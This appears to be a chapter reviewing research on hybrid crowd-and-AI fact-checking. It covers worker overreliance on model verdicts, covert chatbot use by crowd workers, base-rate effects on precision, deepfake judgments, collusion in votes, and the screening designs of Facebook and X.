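*Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) tested a fact-checking tool with Mechanical Turk workers. The tool predicted each article's position on a claim from its headline, then combined this with the source's estimated reputation, as in the same group's model for weighing articles and sources. Its predictions were right about 70% of the time.

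In the first experiment, 113 workers judged five claims on a five-step scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". About half saw only the headlines and their sources. The others also saw the tool's predictions about each article and source. After judging the claims, everyone saw the tool's overall verdict and could change their answers.

One false claim was that Tiger Woods was serving a suspension for failing a drug test. Many of the articles denied it, but the tool misclassified eight out of ten. Its training data contained many articles that supported a different claim about Woods, so it associated his name with support. Workers who saw these predictions made larger errors on average than workers who saw only the headlines.

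Across the five claims, wrong predictions about the articles increased workers' errors somewhat more than correct ones reduced them, though the benefit of correct predictions narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers estimate that two correct predictions and eight wrong ones, the mix for the Woods claim, would raise the odds of a larger error by about 65%, but this figure is rough because it is based on only five claims. Workers who had not seen the predictions were more likely to revise their answers after seeing the overall verdict, and those revisions helped when the verdict was good and hurt when it was bad.

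Trust may not be the only reason workers repeated the tool's answer. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, so repeating the answer was the quickest way to earn the $1.25. Nguyen and colleagues think only a small minority repeated it to save time.

A second experiment tested whether workers would do better if they could correct the tool. Using sliders, 58 workers could change the tool's reading of an article or its rating of a source, and the verdict updated immediately. Another 51 saw the same information but could not adjust it. Workers won or lost up to 20 points per claim, depending on their confidence, and learned the correct answer after each one.

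The slider group scored 1.7 points more per claim, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Its advantage came from the three claims on which the tool was less accurate. On the two that the tool got right, some workers in the slider group did worse than those without sliders. Use of the sliders fell from 79% of the group on the first claim to about 45% on the last three, and people who used them scored no better than others in the group who did not.

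Nguyen and colleagues suggest that workers learned to question the tool by using the sliders. After seeing how the tool got the Woods claim wrong, they may have trusted it less on the next claim, even if they didn't move the sliders. An operator might get the same benefit more easily by first showing each worker a few examples of the model's mistakes. Sliders also let workers lower the rating of every source they dislike until the tool gives the verdict they want.

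### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A model can also help workers by finding material for them to read. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared this with showing workers the model's opinion. They used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool other readers. Eighty Prolific workers in five groups of 16 judged 20 claims each. The first group saw only the claims, and the second also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search model had picked. Instead of the passages, the third group saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which had read them and said whether the claim was true. The fourth group saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two GPT-3.5 arguments, one that the claim was true and one that it was false.

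| What workers saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, workers were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. GPT-3.5's own answers were right 78% of the time, so an operator who paid workers to judge claims using its explanations would have got slightly less accurate verdicts than the model's own.

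The last column matters more for a hybrid system. If workers' mistakes were otherwise independent, a majority of five would correct about 57% of the model's errors after reading the passages, but only 24% after reading the explanation. Showing workers both the passages and the explanation did not solve this problem, although they spent as long on the task as with the passages alone. Showing them arguments for both sides made them less likely to accept GPT-3.5's mistakes, but also less accurate when its explanation was right. GPT-3.5 could write a persuasive case for a false claim, sometimes by inventing a fact.

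Jain and colleagues found much the same with a stronger AI fact-checker and a harder test, the 280 sentences on which it had low confidence. They gave nine groups of workers different parts of its output and left a tenth group unaided. Overall accuracy improved significantly only in the group that saw both the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected as evidence. These workers were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. The evidence did not lower their accuracy on sentences that the AI misjudged, where they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided workers.

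When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences that it judged correctly. On its mistakes, they did significantly worse than unaided workers, although the screen warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. Search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference, and neither did a debate format in which the AI argued for both answers.

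The hybrid system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when evidence-assisted workers judged the low-confidence sentences, but practice may explain some of the gain. The 89.3% came from the first round, and the assisted workers came from the same pool in a later round, when many had practised the task. By the final round, unaided workers' individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the hybrid system reached 90.3%. In that round, the evidence brought no significant benefit, and workers who saw the AI's full output and its confidence were less accurate than unaided workers.

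An operator should therefore keep a randomly chosen group of workers unaided and compare them with the assisted workers from time to time. The operator can also ask workers to answer before they see the model's answer. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier research found that this can reduce overreliance. The worker's first answer also gives the operator an independent vote for merging, even if the worker later defers to the model.

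### Summaries to save reading time

Workers spend most of their time in a fact-checking task finding and reading sources, and language models are good at condensing text. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether workers could judge statements from summaries instead of full web pages. They reused the 120 PolitiFact statements from La Barbera and colleagues' Prolific experiment and collected at least ten pages about each. Two groups of 100 Prolific workers saw search results listed as titles and snippets. Clicking a result opened the full page for one group and a list of key points for the other, written by Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. Five workers in each group judged every statement.

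| | Full pages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers matching PolitiFact's exact rating | 31% | 31% |
| Majority verdicts matching the exact rating | 42% | 38% |
| Average error of individual answers, in steps | 1.27 | 1.30 |
| Total time for 600 answers | 23.7 hours | 20.5 hours |
| Cost at $7.25 an hour | $172 | $149 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. When reduced to true or false, the majority verdicts were right on 95 statements for workers with full pages and 97 for workers with summaries. The results are still compatible with a modest loss in accuracy, as summaries could make the average error up to 0.17 steps larger.

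Summaries saved workers a small amount of time. Workers with summaries completed about 15% more judgments in the same time, although Roitero and colleagues write in their conclusion that the number nearly doubled. Cutting working time by 13% would reduce a $200,000 bill for routed posts by about $27,000. Summaries could not save much more because workers already read so little. In both groups, about 85% opened just one result per statement.

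Summaries are also riskier if most workers open only the top result, because an error or omission in its summary can mislead all of them at once. Workers with summaries agreed with each other significantly more than workers with full pages, but they were no more accurate. Some of the extra agreement may have come from reading the same few points. A summary at least leaves the verdict to the worker. An operator could limit shared errors by giving each of the five workers a summary of a different page.

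### Chatbots behind the operator's back

All these experiments controlled what workers saw. On a labour platform, a worker can paste the post into a chatbot and submit its answer as their own. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated how many Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarize text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) gives the estimate as 30% to 40% of workers, while The Next Web gives a figure of up to 46%, which appears to come from the same research. The 2026 paper also cites a 2025 survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models for open-ended questions.

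These figures are for writing tasks, and the rate in fact-checking could be higher or lower. Summarizing a text is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, whereas choosing "true" or "false" takes one click. If one in three answers were copied from the operator's model, a majority vote of five workers would correct only half of the model's mistakes.

Workers probably use a variety of chatbots, and a different chatbot will sometimes be right when the operator's model is wrong. When that happens, the damage is smaller than in the example. Covert use can even improve the answers, because a current chatbot may be more accurate than the worker who consults it. But the operator could have bought the same answers directly for a tiny fraction of a worker's pay, and would have known that they came from a chatbot.

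Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly specialists in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed responses that appeared to come from a language model. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years of experience. These figures don't measure how many workers used a language model, and researchers worried about chatbots were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

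### Why detection fails

The 44 researchers relied mainly on impressions to spot AI use. Nearly two-thirds mentioned a style that sounded like AI, and the same share mentioned unusually fast answers. Just under a third had seen very similar responses from several workers. Only five had used automatic detectors, which are much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or when the subject differs from their training data. Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to identify.

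Mistakes in detecting chatbot use cost workers money. Of the 44 researchers, 39% rejected suspicious submissions and the same share blocked workers. If 10% of answers came from chatbots, a detector that caught 80% of them but also flagged 5% of honest answers would flag 80 chatbot answers and 45 honest ones in every 1,000. More than a third of the flagged answers would then be honest.

A true-or-false answer contains no writing style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a check for this case that looks at patterns of agreement. The operator first labels the posts with a popular language model, then takes only the posts to which it gave one label, say "false". Within that group, the operator compares how often a worker agrees with another worker about the same post and how often their answers match on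 two different posts:

score = agreement on the same post − agreement on different posts

A worker who copies the model will answer "false" to every post in the group. The copier's answers therefore match another worker's equally often whether the two are judging the same post or different posts, so the copier's expected score is zero. Honest workers respond to details that vary from post to post, so they agree more often when judging the same post than when judging different ones.

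Suppose 80% of the posts that the model calls false really are false, and honest workers are independently right 75% of the time. Two of them agree about the same post 62.5% of the time. Each answers "false" to 65% of these posts, so their answers to two different posts match 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of the time. An honest worker's expected score is the difference between these two rates, 0.08, while a copier's is zero. If each post provides one comparison, it takes about 300 posts for the honest worker's expected score to reach twice its standard error. This method therefore cannot show whether a worker who judges only eight statements is copying, but an average across many workers can still show whether the crowd adds anything to the model.

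The check also gets weaker as models improve. If 97% of the posts that the model calls false are false, the honest worker's expected score falls to about 0.015. Honest workers then look almost the same as copiers, because their answers add little information to the model's label.

Zhang and colleagues tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels and five language models, and simulated the cheating workers. The method was more robust than the alternatives on mixed crowds. It works best when the operator uses the same model that workers are copying. It can fail against someone who forms an opinion first and then decides post by post whether to use the chatbot's answer, although most people who want to save time wouldn't go to that much effort.

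### What requesters do instead

Most researchers try to discourage chatbot use because they cannot reliably catch it. Of the 44 researchers in the survey who had seen it, 41 had expected it, and 31 of those 41 had taken precautions. About two-thirds of the 31 warned workers against using language models, and 61% included attention checks. A third disabled copying and pasting, and a fifth added CAPTCHA puzzles.

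Each measure has an obvious way around it. A warning may give workers the idea of using a chatbot, and someone who cannot copy a short post can retype it or photograph the screen. Attention checks were designed to catch people who don't read the question, so they don't catch a chatbot, which processes every word. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite research on autonomous agents that complete whole surveys and pass standard quality checks. Prolific's authenticity check is for written answers, so it does not help when the task is to choose a label.

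Other researchers change the work itself by making tasks shorter and more interesting, paying enough for the time required, or hiring a small group whose answers they can review regularly. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest restricting some studies to mobile phones, where switching between apps is less convenient, though phones increasingly have built-in assistants. A small regular team is probably the most dependable option for screening posts, but it lacks much of the speed and scale that made crowd work attractive.

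An operator can also allow chatbots openly. About half of the 120 researchers who answered a question on acceptable use approved of chatbot use in some situations, and 8% specifically mentioned factual tasks. Workers could then say which tool they used and attach the source they checked. For the Millbrook post, a worker could find the health department's notice through either a chatbot or a search engine, provided that the worker opened the notice and read it.

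Whatever the rules, the operator can measure the quantity in the table at the start of this section. This requires a sample of posts with reference labels, mixing posts the model got wrong with posts it got right so that workers cannot guess the pattern. If the crowd corrects few of the model's mistakes, its answers are of little use to the hybrid, even if nobody has cheated.

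## False alarms, breaking news, fabricated video and manipulation

Many experiments, including Zeng and colleagues' and the SAMS test, used about as many false items as true ones. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities* (2024) describes one collection with 48% fake news and another whose makers discarded ordinary users until there were as many of them as fake accounts. False posts make up a much smaller share of real feeds, so a system that does well on an even mix can produce mostly false alarms on a real feed.

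Suppose an operator screens a million posts, 1% of which are false. The classifier catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Five workers then review each flagged post, and their majority verdict is right 85% of the time.

| | False posts | True posts | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
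| Still flagged after the crowd's review | 7,650 | 14,850 | 34% |

The crowd clears most of the false alarms, but it also drops 1,350 false posts that the classifier had caught, and it never sees the 1,000 that the classifier missed. About two-thirds of the remaining flags are still wrong. At $1 per post for five answers, the review costs $108,000, or about $14 for each false post confirmed. Working alone, the crowd would wrongly flag 15% of the 990,000 true posts, or 148,500. Only about 5% of its flags would be right, and the review would cost $1 million.

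Having crowd workers check the classifier's flags therefore removes many false alarms, provided that the workers' errors are independent of the classifier's. If an alarming tone misleads both, the workers might uphold 40% of the false alarms instead of 15%, and precision would then be 16%.

Reducing the classifier's false alarms would help even more. If it wrongly flagged 1% of true posts and still caught 90% of the false ones, 48% of its flags would be right before any crowd worker checked them. Catching every false post while still flagging 10% of true ones would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. A BERT spam filter in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) wrongly flagged only 0.82% of legitimate text messages. If 1% of messages were spam and the filter caught them all, 45% of its flags would still be wrong.

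### How much of a real feed is false

The 1% in this example is close to what researchers found on Facebook in 2020. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) measured how much content American adults saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Such content made up 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram, according to Marian-Andrei Rizoiu in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026).

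Counting posts from untrustworthy sources is a rough substitute for counting false posts, because it includes those sources' true posts and misses false posts from everyone else. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) counted false posts directly in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*. Of the 12.1 million posts that Americans reshared at least 100 times around the 2020 election, fact-checkers rated about 114,000, or 0.9%, false. Only about 16,000 of those came from sources classed as untrustworthy. The true share of false posts is probably higher than 0.9%, because fact-checkers never looked at most of the posts.

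Rates are much higher among popular posts on contentious subjects. For Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), fact-checkers in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain judged posts from October 2025 about the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics. The sample gave more weight to posts with more views. Misinformation made up about 25% of the sample on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

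These percentages depend on the keywords the researchers searched for, half of which were ambiguous or typical of misleading claims. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (2026), Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues analyzed the project's previous round and found that the choice of keywords could add more uncertainty than the sampling of posts.

The next table applies the classifier and crowd from the first example to some of these base rates.

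| Share of posts that are false | Similar to | Precision of the classifier | Precision after the crowd's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Instagram feeds, 2020 | 1% | 5% |
| 1% | Facebook feeds, 2020 | 8% | 34% |
| 11% | X, contentious topics, 2025 | 53% | 86% |
| 25% | TikTok, contentious topics, 2025 | 75% | 94% |

An operator can move down this table without a better classifier or crowd by screening only widely viewed posts on risky subjects. Science Feedback used GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive language model, to remove irrelevant posts from its collection, and a platform could do the same. However, the operator will then miss false posts on other subjects.

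### The first days of a story

When a story breaks, the classifier has no training examples about it, no fact-check exists and workers find little by searching. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that the first fact-check came a median of three days after a narrative peaked on X. By the time of the median first fact-check, 79% of the posts had appeared.

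Models without web search do badly on recent claims. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o was right on 70% of claims from before 2024 but only 49% of the newest ones. In *CommunityFact* (2026), a test on claims newer than the models, every model without web search scored below the weakest model with it. Some claims are new only in their wording, and *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) shows that a model can often check those using older facts.

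Search works well once reporters have covered an event. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put questions about emerging news to six chatbots over 14 days. The chatbots averaged 88% accuracy, and the best reached about 95%. Those questions had answers in published news, but a fresh rumour may concern something no reporter has looked into. Models can also overlook available evidence, as *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found with facts that had changed since the models' training. In August 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots repeated false claims before and after it published articles about those claims.

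Workers who search may do worse than workers who don't. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked Americans to judge popular articles within 48 hours of publication and encouraged a random half to search online first. The half encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. In a second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called it false or misleading switched to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false or misleading".

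Aslett and colleagues attribute the effect to data voids, which are topics for which searches return mainly unreliable pages. Low-quality sites copy each other's stories and repeat distinctive phrases, so searching for one of these phrases turns up several pages that seem to confirm the claim. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality results.

This seems to contradict Resnick and colleagues, whose workers judged better after searching. The choice of articles may explain part of the difference. Aslett and colleagues found that searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources. If searching makes people more willing to believe such sources, it improves their judgments of true articles but worsens their judgments of false ones, so the overall result depends on the mix of true and false articles. Resnick and colleagues' workers also had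 to pass a quiz and paste in the best evidence they found.

When Aslett and colleagues repeated the second experiment with new people three to six months after the articles appeared, searching still raised belief in the false ones by 6.6 points, compared with 7.1 points when they were fresh. Roitero and colleagues also found that the age of a COVID-19 statement had no apparent effect on workers' accuracy, but PolitiFact had already rated every statement, so the study did not test claims that no one had yet checked. The results seem to depend on how easy it is to find good evidence, and age is only a rough guide to that.

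Combining crowd answers with machine learning has helped a little on new articles. Sanderson and Tucker's team fed the answers of its 72-hour crowds into machine-learning models. Most did no better than simple voting, but two reached 68%, close to the 69.4% that a single fact-checker scored on the same articles. Because these two were the best of several attempts, their lead over voting may be partly luck.

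For most breaking news, then, adding a second source does not fix the failure. If the crowd's accuracy falls to 60%, its judgment that a post is false multiplies the odds that the post is false by only 1.5, which would raise the 8% precision in the first example to 12%. If the workers and a model that searches the web both read the pages in a data void, the second source makes matters worse, because their agreement looks like confirmation.

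Reviewers can still judge a new claim if existing records show whether it is true. Mendes and colleagues' system identified ivermectin as a trending COVID-19 treatment five days before the earliest debunking article their reviewers found. The reviewers did not need that article because they could look up whether regulators had approved the drug. Reviewers could likewise check the Millbrook rumour against the health department's notice, which was already public. Where no such record exists, an operator could allow the answer "not yet known" and check again later, but by then most people who will see the post may already have seen it.

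### Fabricated video

Workers can inspect a video even when there is nothing to search for, but they often fail to notice a fake. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) tested whether workers on Prolific could spot deepfakes, which are videos whose picture or sound has been altered or generated with AI. They ran the study in October 2025 with 48 videos from each of two research collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge. A quarter of the videos were authentic, and the rest had altered sound, altered pictures or both. Each worker was paid £1.50 to judge four videos, and each video received ten judgments. Nearly all the workers lived in the United States.

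| | AV-Deepfake1M | Trusted Media Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a video | 7 seconds | 56 seconds |
| Fakes missed, individual answers | 55% | 37% |
| Fakes missed, majority vote | 72% | 44% |
| Authentic videos flagged, individual answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Authentic videos flagged, majority vote | 8% | 8% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 44% | 65% |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.11 | 0.35 |

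Neither crowd was more accurate than labeling every video a fake, which would have been right 75% of the time. On AV-Deepfake1M, voting made the crowd miss more fakes because the average worker already missed more than half of them. The researchers also counted ties as authentic, so a tied vote on a fake was a miss. Voting reduced false alarms to 8%, but that is only one of the twelve authentic videos in each collection, and the true rate could easily be several times higher.

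Workers who noticed a fake often could not tell what was wrong with it. When they flagged Trusted Media Challenge videos in which only the sound was fake, they blamed the picture alone in 72% of their answers and the sound alone in 1%. Workers' explanations may therefore be a poor guide for operators deciding which kind of detector to run next.

Soprano and colleagues did not run an automatic detector on the same videos, so their experiment does not directly compare people with detectors. Earlier research they review shows that detectors can do well on standard test collections but lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar techniques, with severe losses on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. People and detectors also make different mistakes. According to the review, Groh and colleagues found in 2022 that combining human and model predictions can improve accuracy, but that a misleading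 model prediction can push people toward the wrong answer. Workers who judged written claims with an AI's help had the same problem.

How much a crowd helps depends on how the operator combines its verdicts with the detector's. For example, a hypothetical detector might catch 80% of fakes and wrongly flag 10% of authentic videos, with mistakes independent of those made by the AV-Deepfake1M crowd. If the system flags a video when either the detector or the crowd does, it catches 86% of fakes but wrongly flags 17.5% of authentic videos. If it flags a video only when both do, it wrongly flags less than 1% of authentic videos but catches only 22% of fakes. The crowd can therefore help confirm a detector's flags, but it misses most of the fakes that the detector misses.

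The need for screening is growing. Science Feedback found that about 24% of the misinformation in its TikTok sample and 19% in its YouTube sample was AI-generated, including videos of invented doctors. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of such content carried a visible label. The two research collections date from 2022 and 2024, so today's fakes are probably harder to spot than the ones they contain. Checking whether a video is authentic is also not enough, because a genuine video can appear under a false caption.

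### Attacks on the crowd, the classifier and the evidence

People who want a false post to pass screening can try to influence the workers' votes. The table shows how often a majority of five reaches the right verdict on a false post when part of the worker pool is dishonest or careless. The remaining workers are each right 75% of the time, independently of one another.

| Share of the pool | These workers always vote "true" | These workers answer at random |
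|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 80% | 87% |
| 20% | 68% | 84% |
| One third | 50% | 79% |

Coordinated voting does much more damage than carelessness because the dishonest votes all favor the same answer. Replacing a few answers had much the same effect in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

The table assumes the system assigns posts at random. If workers can choose their posts, three colluders are enough to decide any five-person vote. With random assignment, a group that makes up 5% of a large pool gets a majority on only about one post in 860. Random assignment adds nothing to the wage bill, but it prevents the operator from giving the Millbrook post to people who live near Millbrook.

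Test questions catch careless workers, but in Roitero and colleagues' COVID-19 task they raised the cost of each usable judgment from 19 cents to 25. They are a weaker defence against workers who collude, who can answer the test questions honestly and lie only about the post they care about.

Giving reliable workers more weight has mixed results. Soprano and colleagues weighted each worker's judgment of a video by that worker's accuracy on the other videos they had judged. The number of fakes the crowd caught rose from 20 to 24 of the 36 in the Trusted Media Challenge collection, and from 10 to 13 in AV-Deepfake1M. False alarms also rose, from one authentic video to two in the first collection and from one to three in the second. Neither change in accuracy was statistically significant, and the method requires videos that the operator already knows to be real or fake. CAND, which weights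 users without reference labels, performed well in its own manipulation tests.

The classifier can limit the damage from coordinated votes only if the system merges both verdicts and does not treat the votes as independent.

An attacker can instead reword a post until the classifier labels it true. A worker who reads the new version will usually recognise the same claim, so merging can correct the error. Routing will not correct it if the classifier is confident, though the random audits in La Barbera and colleagues' framework would catch some of these posts.

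Developers can train a classifier on altered messages to make it harder to fool. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, a BERT model trained this way was robust to changes in wording, and the training required extra computing rather than extra paid labor. Spam is easier to detect than false claims, though, because a spam message usually has to keep its link or offer to be useful to the sender, while a false claim can be completely reworded.

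Wording also affects language models that give a verdict with an explanation. *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, found that 57% of explanations shifted to fit a claim after the researchers reworded it. Turning claims into questions significantly reduced invented detail. An operator can do this automatically before asking for a verdict, at almost no cost.

The most damaging attack on a hybrid system may be to fill search results with pages that support a false claim, which can mislead both the workers and a model that uses search. Current chatbots have some resistance to this. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard that used false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results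 fared worse. On subjects like these, a worker with an ordinary search engine could be easier to deceive than the model.

### Languages with few workers and little data

Most of the crowds in these experiments were American, and much of the training data is in English. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research showing that classifiers trained in one language often perform poorly in others, and that many countries outside the United States lack reliable data on the scale of misinformation. Language models reduce the need for local training data, but *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found significant weaknesses in their fact-checking of underrepresented languages.

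An overall accuracy figure can hide such a weakness. If 95% of a platform's posts are in a language where the system is 92% accurate, and the other 5% are in one where it is 52% accurate, the average is still 90%. According to *CommunityFact*, tests that report only a single average hide failures in particular languages. An operator needs a labeled sample and a separate confidence threshold for each language, but labelers are hardest to find for the languages where the system most needs checking.

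Crowd workers are a poor remedy when there are few of them. Xia and colleagues had to discard their crowd's labels even in Chinese, one of the most widely spoken languages. A small pool is also easier to take over. Ten coordinated accounts make up 1% of a pool of 1,000 workers but a third of a pool of 30, which is enough to leave a five-person vote on a false post with only about a 50% chance of being right.

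In these languages, the second source often fails to correct the first one's errors because both have the same weaknesses. Evidence from another language can sometimes help. Research cited by Amarasinghe and colleagues found that about a third of repeated false claims appear in more than one language, so a system could match a post to a fact-check in another language and ask a local worker only whether both concern the same claim. For a rumour that stays within one language community, the operator still needs someone who can read it and knows the place it is about.

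## Crowd and AI screening on Facebook and X

Facebook and X have users familiar with almost every place and language, but their best-known screening systems use people differently from the experiments. Facebook hired contractors to look for evidence and let ordinary users report posts. X relies on volunteers, who write short corrections and rate one another's work. None of these systems lets a majority vote of paid workers decide whether a post is true.

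### Facebook's paid reviewers

In December 2019, Facebook announced an American pilot known as Community Review. Silverman (2019), in *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster*, described how it would work:

1. A machine-learning model picks out suspicious posts. Its signals include comments that express disbelief and whether the page sharing the post has spread misinformation before.
2. A group of contractors identify the post's main claim and search for sources that support or contradict it.
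3. Professional fact-checkers see the contractors' collective assessment, use it to choose which posts to review, and make the final decision.

The contractors worked part-time, according to Axios' *Facebook adding part-time fact-checking contractors* (2019). Rappler, a Philippine news site, reported that the company Appen recruited and vetted them.

In this design, the model sends people the posts that look false, whereas routing sends them the posts the model is unsure about. The contractors' answers help determine which posts the fact-checkers review, which can save the fact-checkers a lot of time. In the earlier example where 1% of posts were false, a fact-checker with time for 100 posts would find about eight false ones by picking at random from the classifier's flags, and about 34 by picking from the flags the crowd had upheld.

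Silverman gives the example of a post claiming that a celebrity has died. If the contractors find no other report of the death, they can mark the claim as uncorroborated. This works well for hoaxes, but a true report can also look uncorroborated in its first few minutes, so it helps that fact-checkers make the final decision.

The polling company YouGov checked the contractors for Facebook and found that they were representative of American Facebook users and that their judgments matched what most users would conclude. This match is little evidence of accuracy, since most users can be wrong. Nieman Lab (2020) reported that Facebook's Community Review team also collaborated on Allen and colleagues' test with 207 flagged articles. The good results of that test support the general idea of crowd screening, but the pilot required its contractors to do research, which the test's crowd did not do.

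Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since ended third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduced its own version of X's Community Notes, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Third-party fact-checking was the final stage of Community Review, so the design can no longer run in full in the United States, where Facebook tried it.

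### Learning whose reports to trust

Ordinary users can flag false posts for free, and Facebook launched a tool for this in Germany in 2017. But some people flag whatever they dislike. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2018) presents an algorithm called Detective that learns how reliable each user's flags are. In each round, which could be a day, Detective sends a few posts to an expert, and the platform blocks those the expert judges false.

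Detective estimates how often each user flags false posts and how often they flag true ones. Like a crowd worker's vote, a flag changes the odds that a post is false. A flag from a reliable user who flags 90% of false posts and 10% of true ones multiplies the odds by 9, while a flag from a troll who does the reverse divides them by 9. If 20% of posts are false, the odds start at 0.25. A flag from the reliable user raises the probability to 69%, and a flag from the troll then brings it back to 20%.

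Users who see a post without flagging it also provide some evidence, though not much if they ignore most posts. If the reliable user reviews only one post in ten, a flag still multiplies the odds that the post is false by 9, but the lack of a flag multiplies them by 0.92.

To choose posts for the expert, Detective multiplies the probability that a post is false by the number of people who have yet to see it. A post that is 90% likely to be false and will reach 1,000 more people scores 900. One that is 30% likely to be false and will reach another 10,000 scores 3,000, so it goes to the expert first.

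Detective also learns about users from the expert's verdicts, so if it always acted on its best current estimates, it might keep relying on one slightly reliable user and never discover that another is perfect. Instead, it draws a random plausible value for each user's rates and chooses posts as if those values were correct. The value could be almost anything for a newcomer, but will usually be between 0.71 and 0.87 for someone who has flagged 80 out of 100 false posts. Newcomers' flags therefore sometimes get a post checked, and Detective learns from the result.

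Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, this method eventually does as well as an algorithm that knows every user's accuracy from the start, but they warn that this may take a long time.

Detective was tested on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, with simulated posts and flags. By default, about a third of the users were right 90% of the time, a third were malicious and wrong 90% of the time, and the rest guessed. The expert checked five posts in each of 100 rounds. Detective did nearly as well as a system that was given the list of false posts, even when most users were malicious. A version that treated all users as equally reliable got worse as the share of malicious users grew.

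Someone who is wrong 90% of the time is easy to identify, but real attackers would be harder to handle. A group could flag posts honestly for months and then lie about one election while still looking reliable. On a platform with billions of users, experts would also check too few posts to show how reliable most users are. CAND, which combines users' reports with machine judgments, does not need expert verdicts, but it has to infer reliability from agreement alone.

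### How X decides which notes to show

X began testing Community Notes in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The scoring model predicts each rating from a few numbers. In its basic form, it is

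predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The algorithm finds the values that best fit the ratings. A rater's viewpoint is the number that best explains whom they tend to agree with. Volunteers are not asked about their politics, but Li and Bakker (2026) note in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this number closely matches political ideology, with negative values on the left and positive ones on the right.

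Suppose the overall average is 0.5, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have one of +1. Ninety left-leaning raters call a note helpful, and ten right-leaning raters call it unhelpful. A helpfulness of 0 and a slant of −0.5 explain every rating:

- Left-leaning raters: 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1
- Right-leaning raters: 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

The note has 90% approval but a helpfulness score of zero. If 80% of each side had rated it helpful, its score would be 0.3. The model thus partly replaces a politically balanced panel, without the need to recruit equal numbers from each side.

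The model also pulls every note's score toward zero, and the effect is largest for notes with few ratings. If the pull is as strong as adding five average ratings, a note whose real ratings are 0.4 above average scores 0.20 after five ratings, 0.32 after twenty and 0.38 after a hundred.

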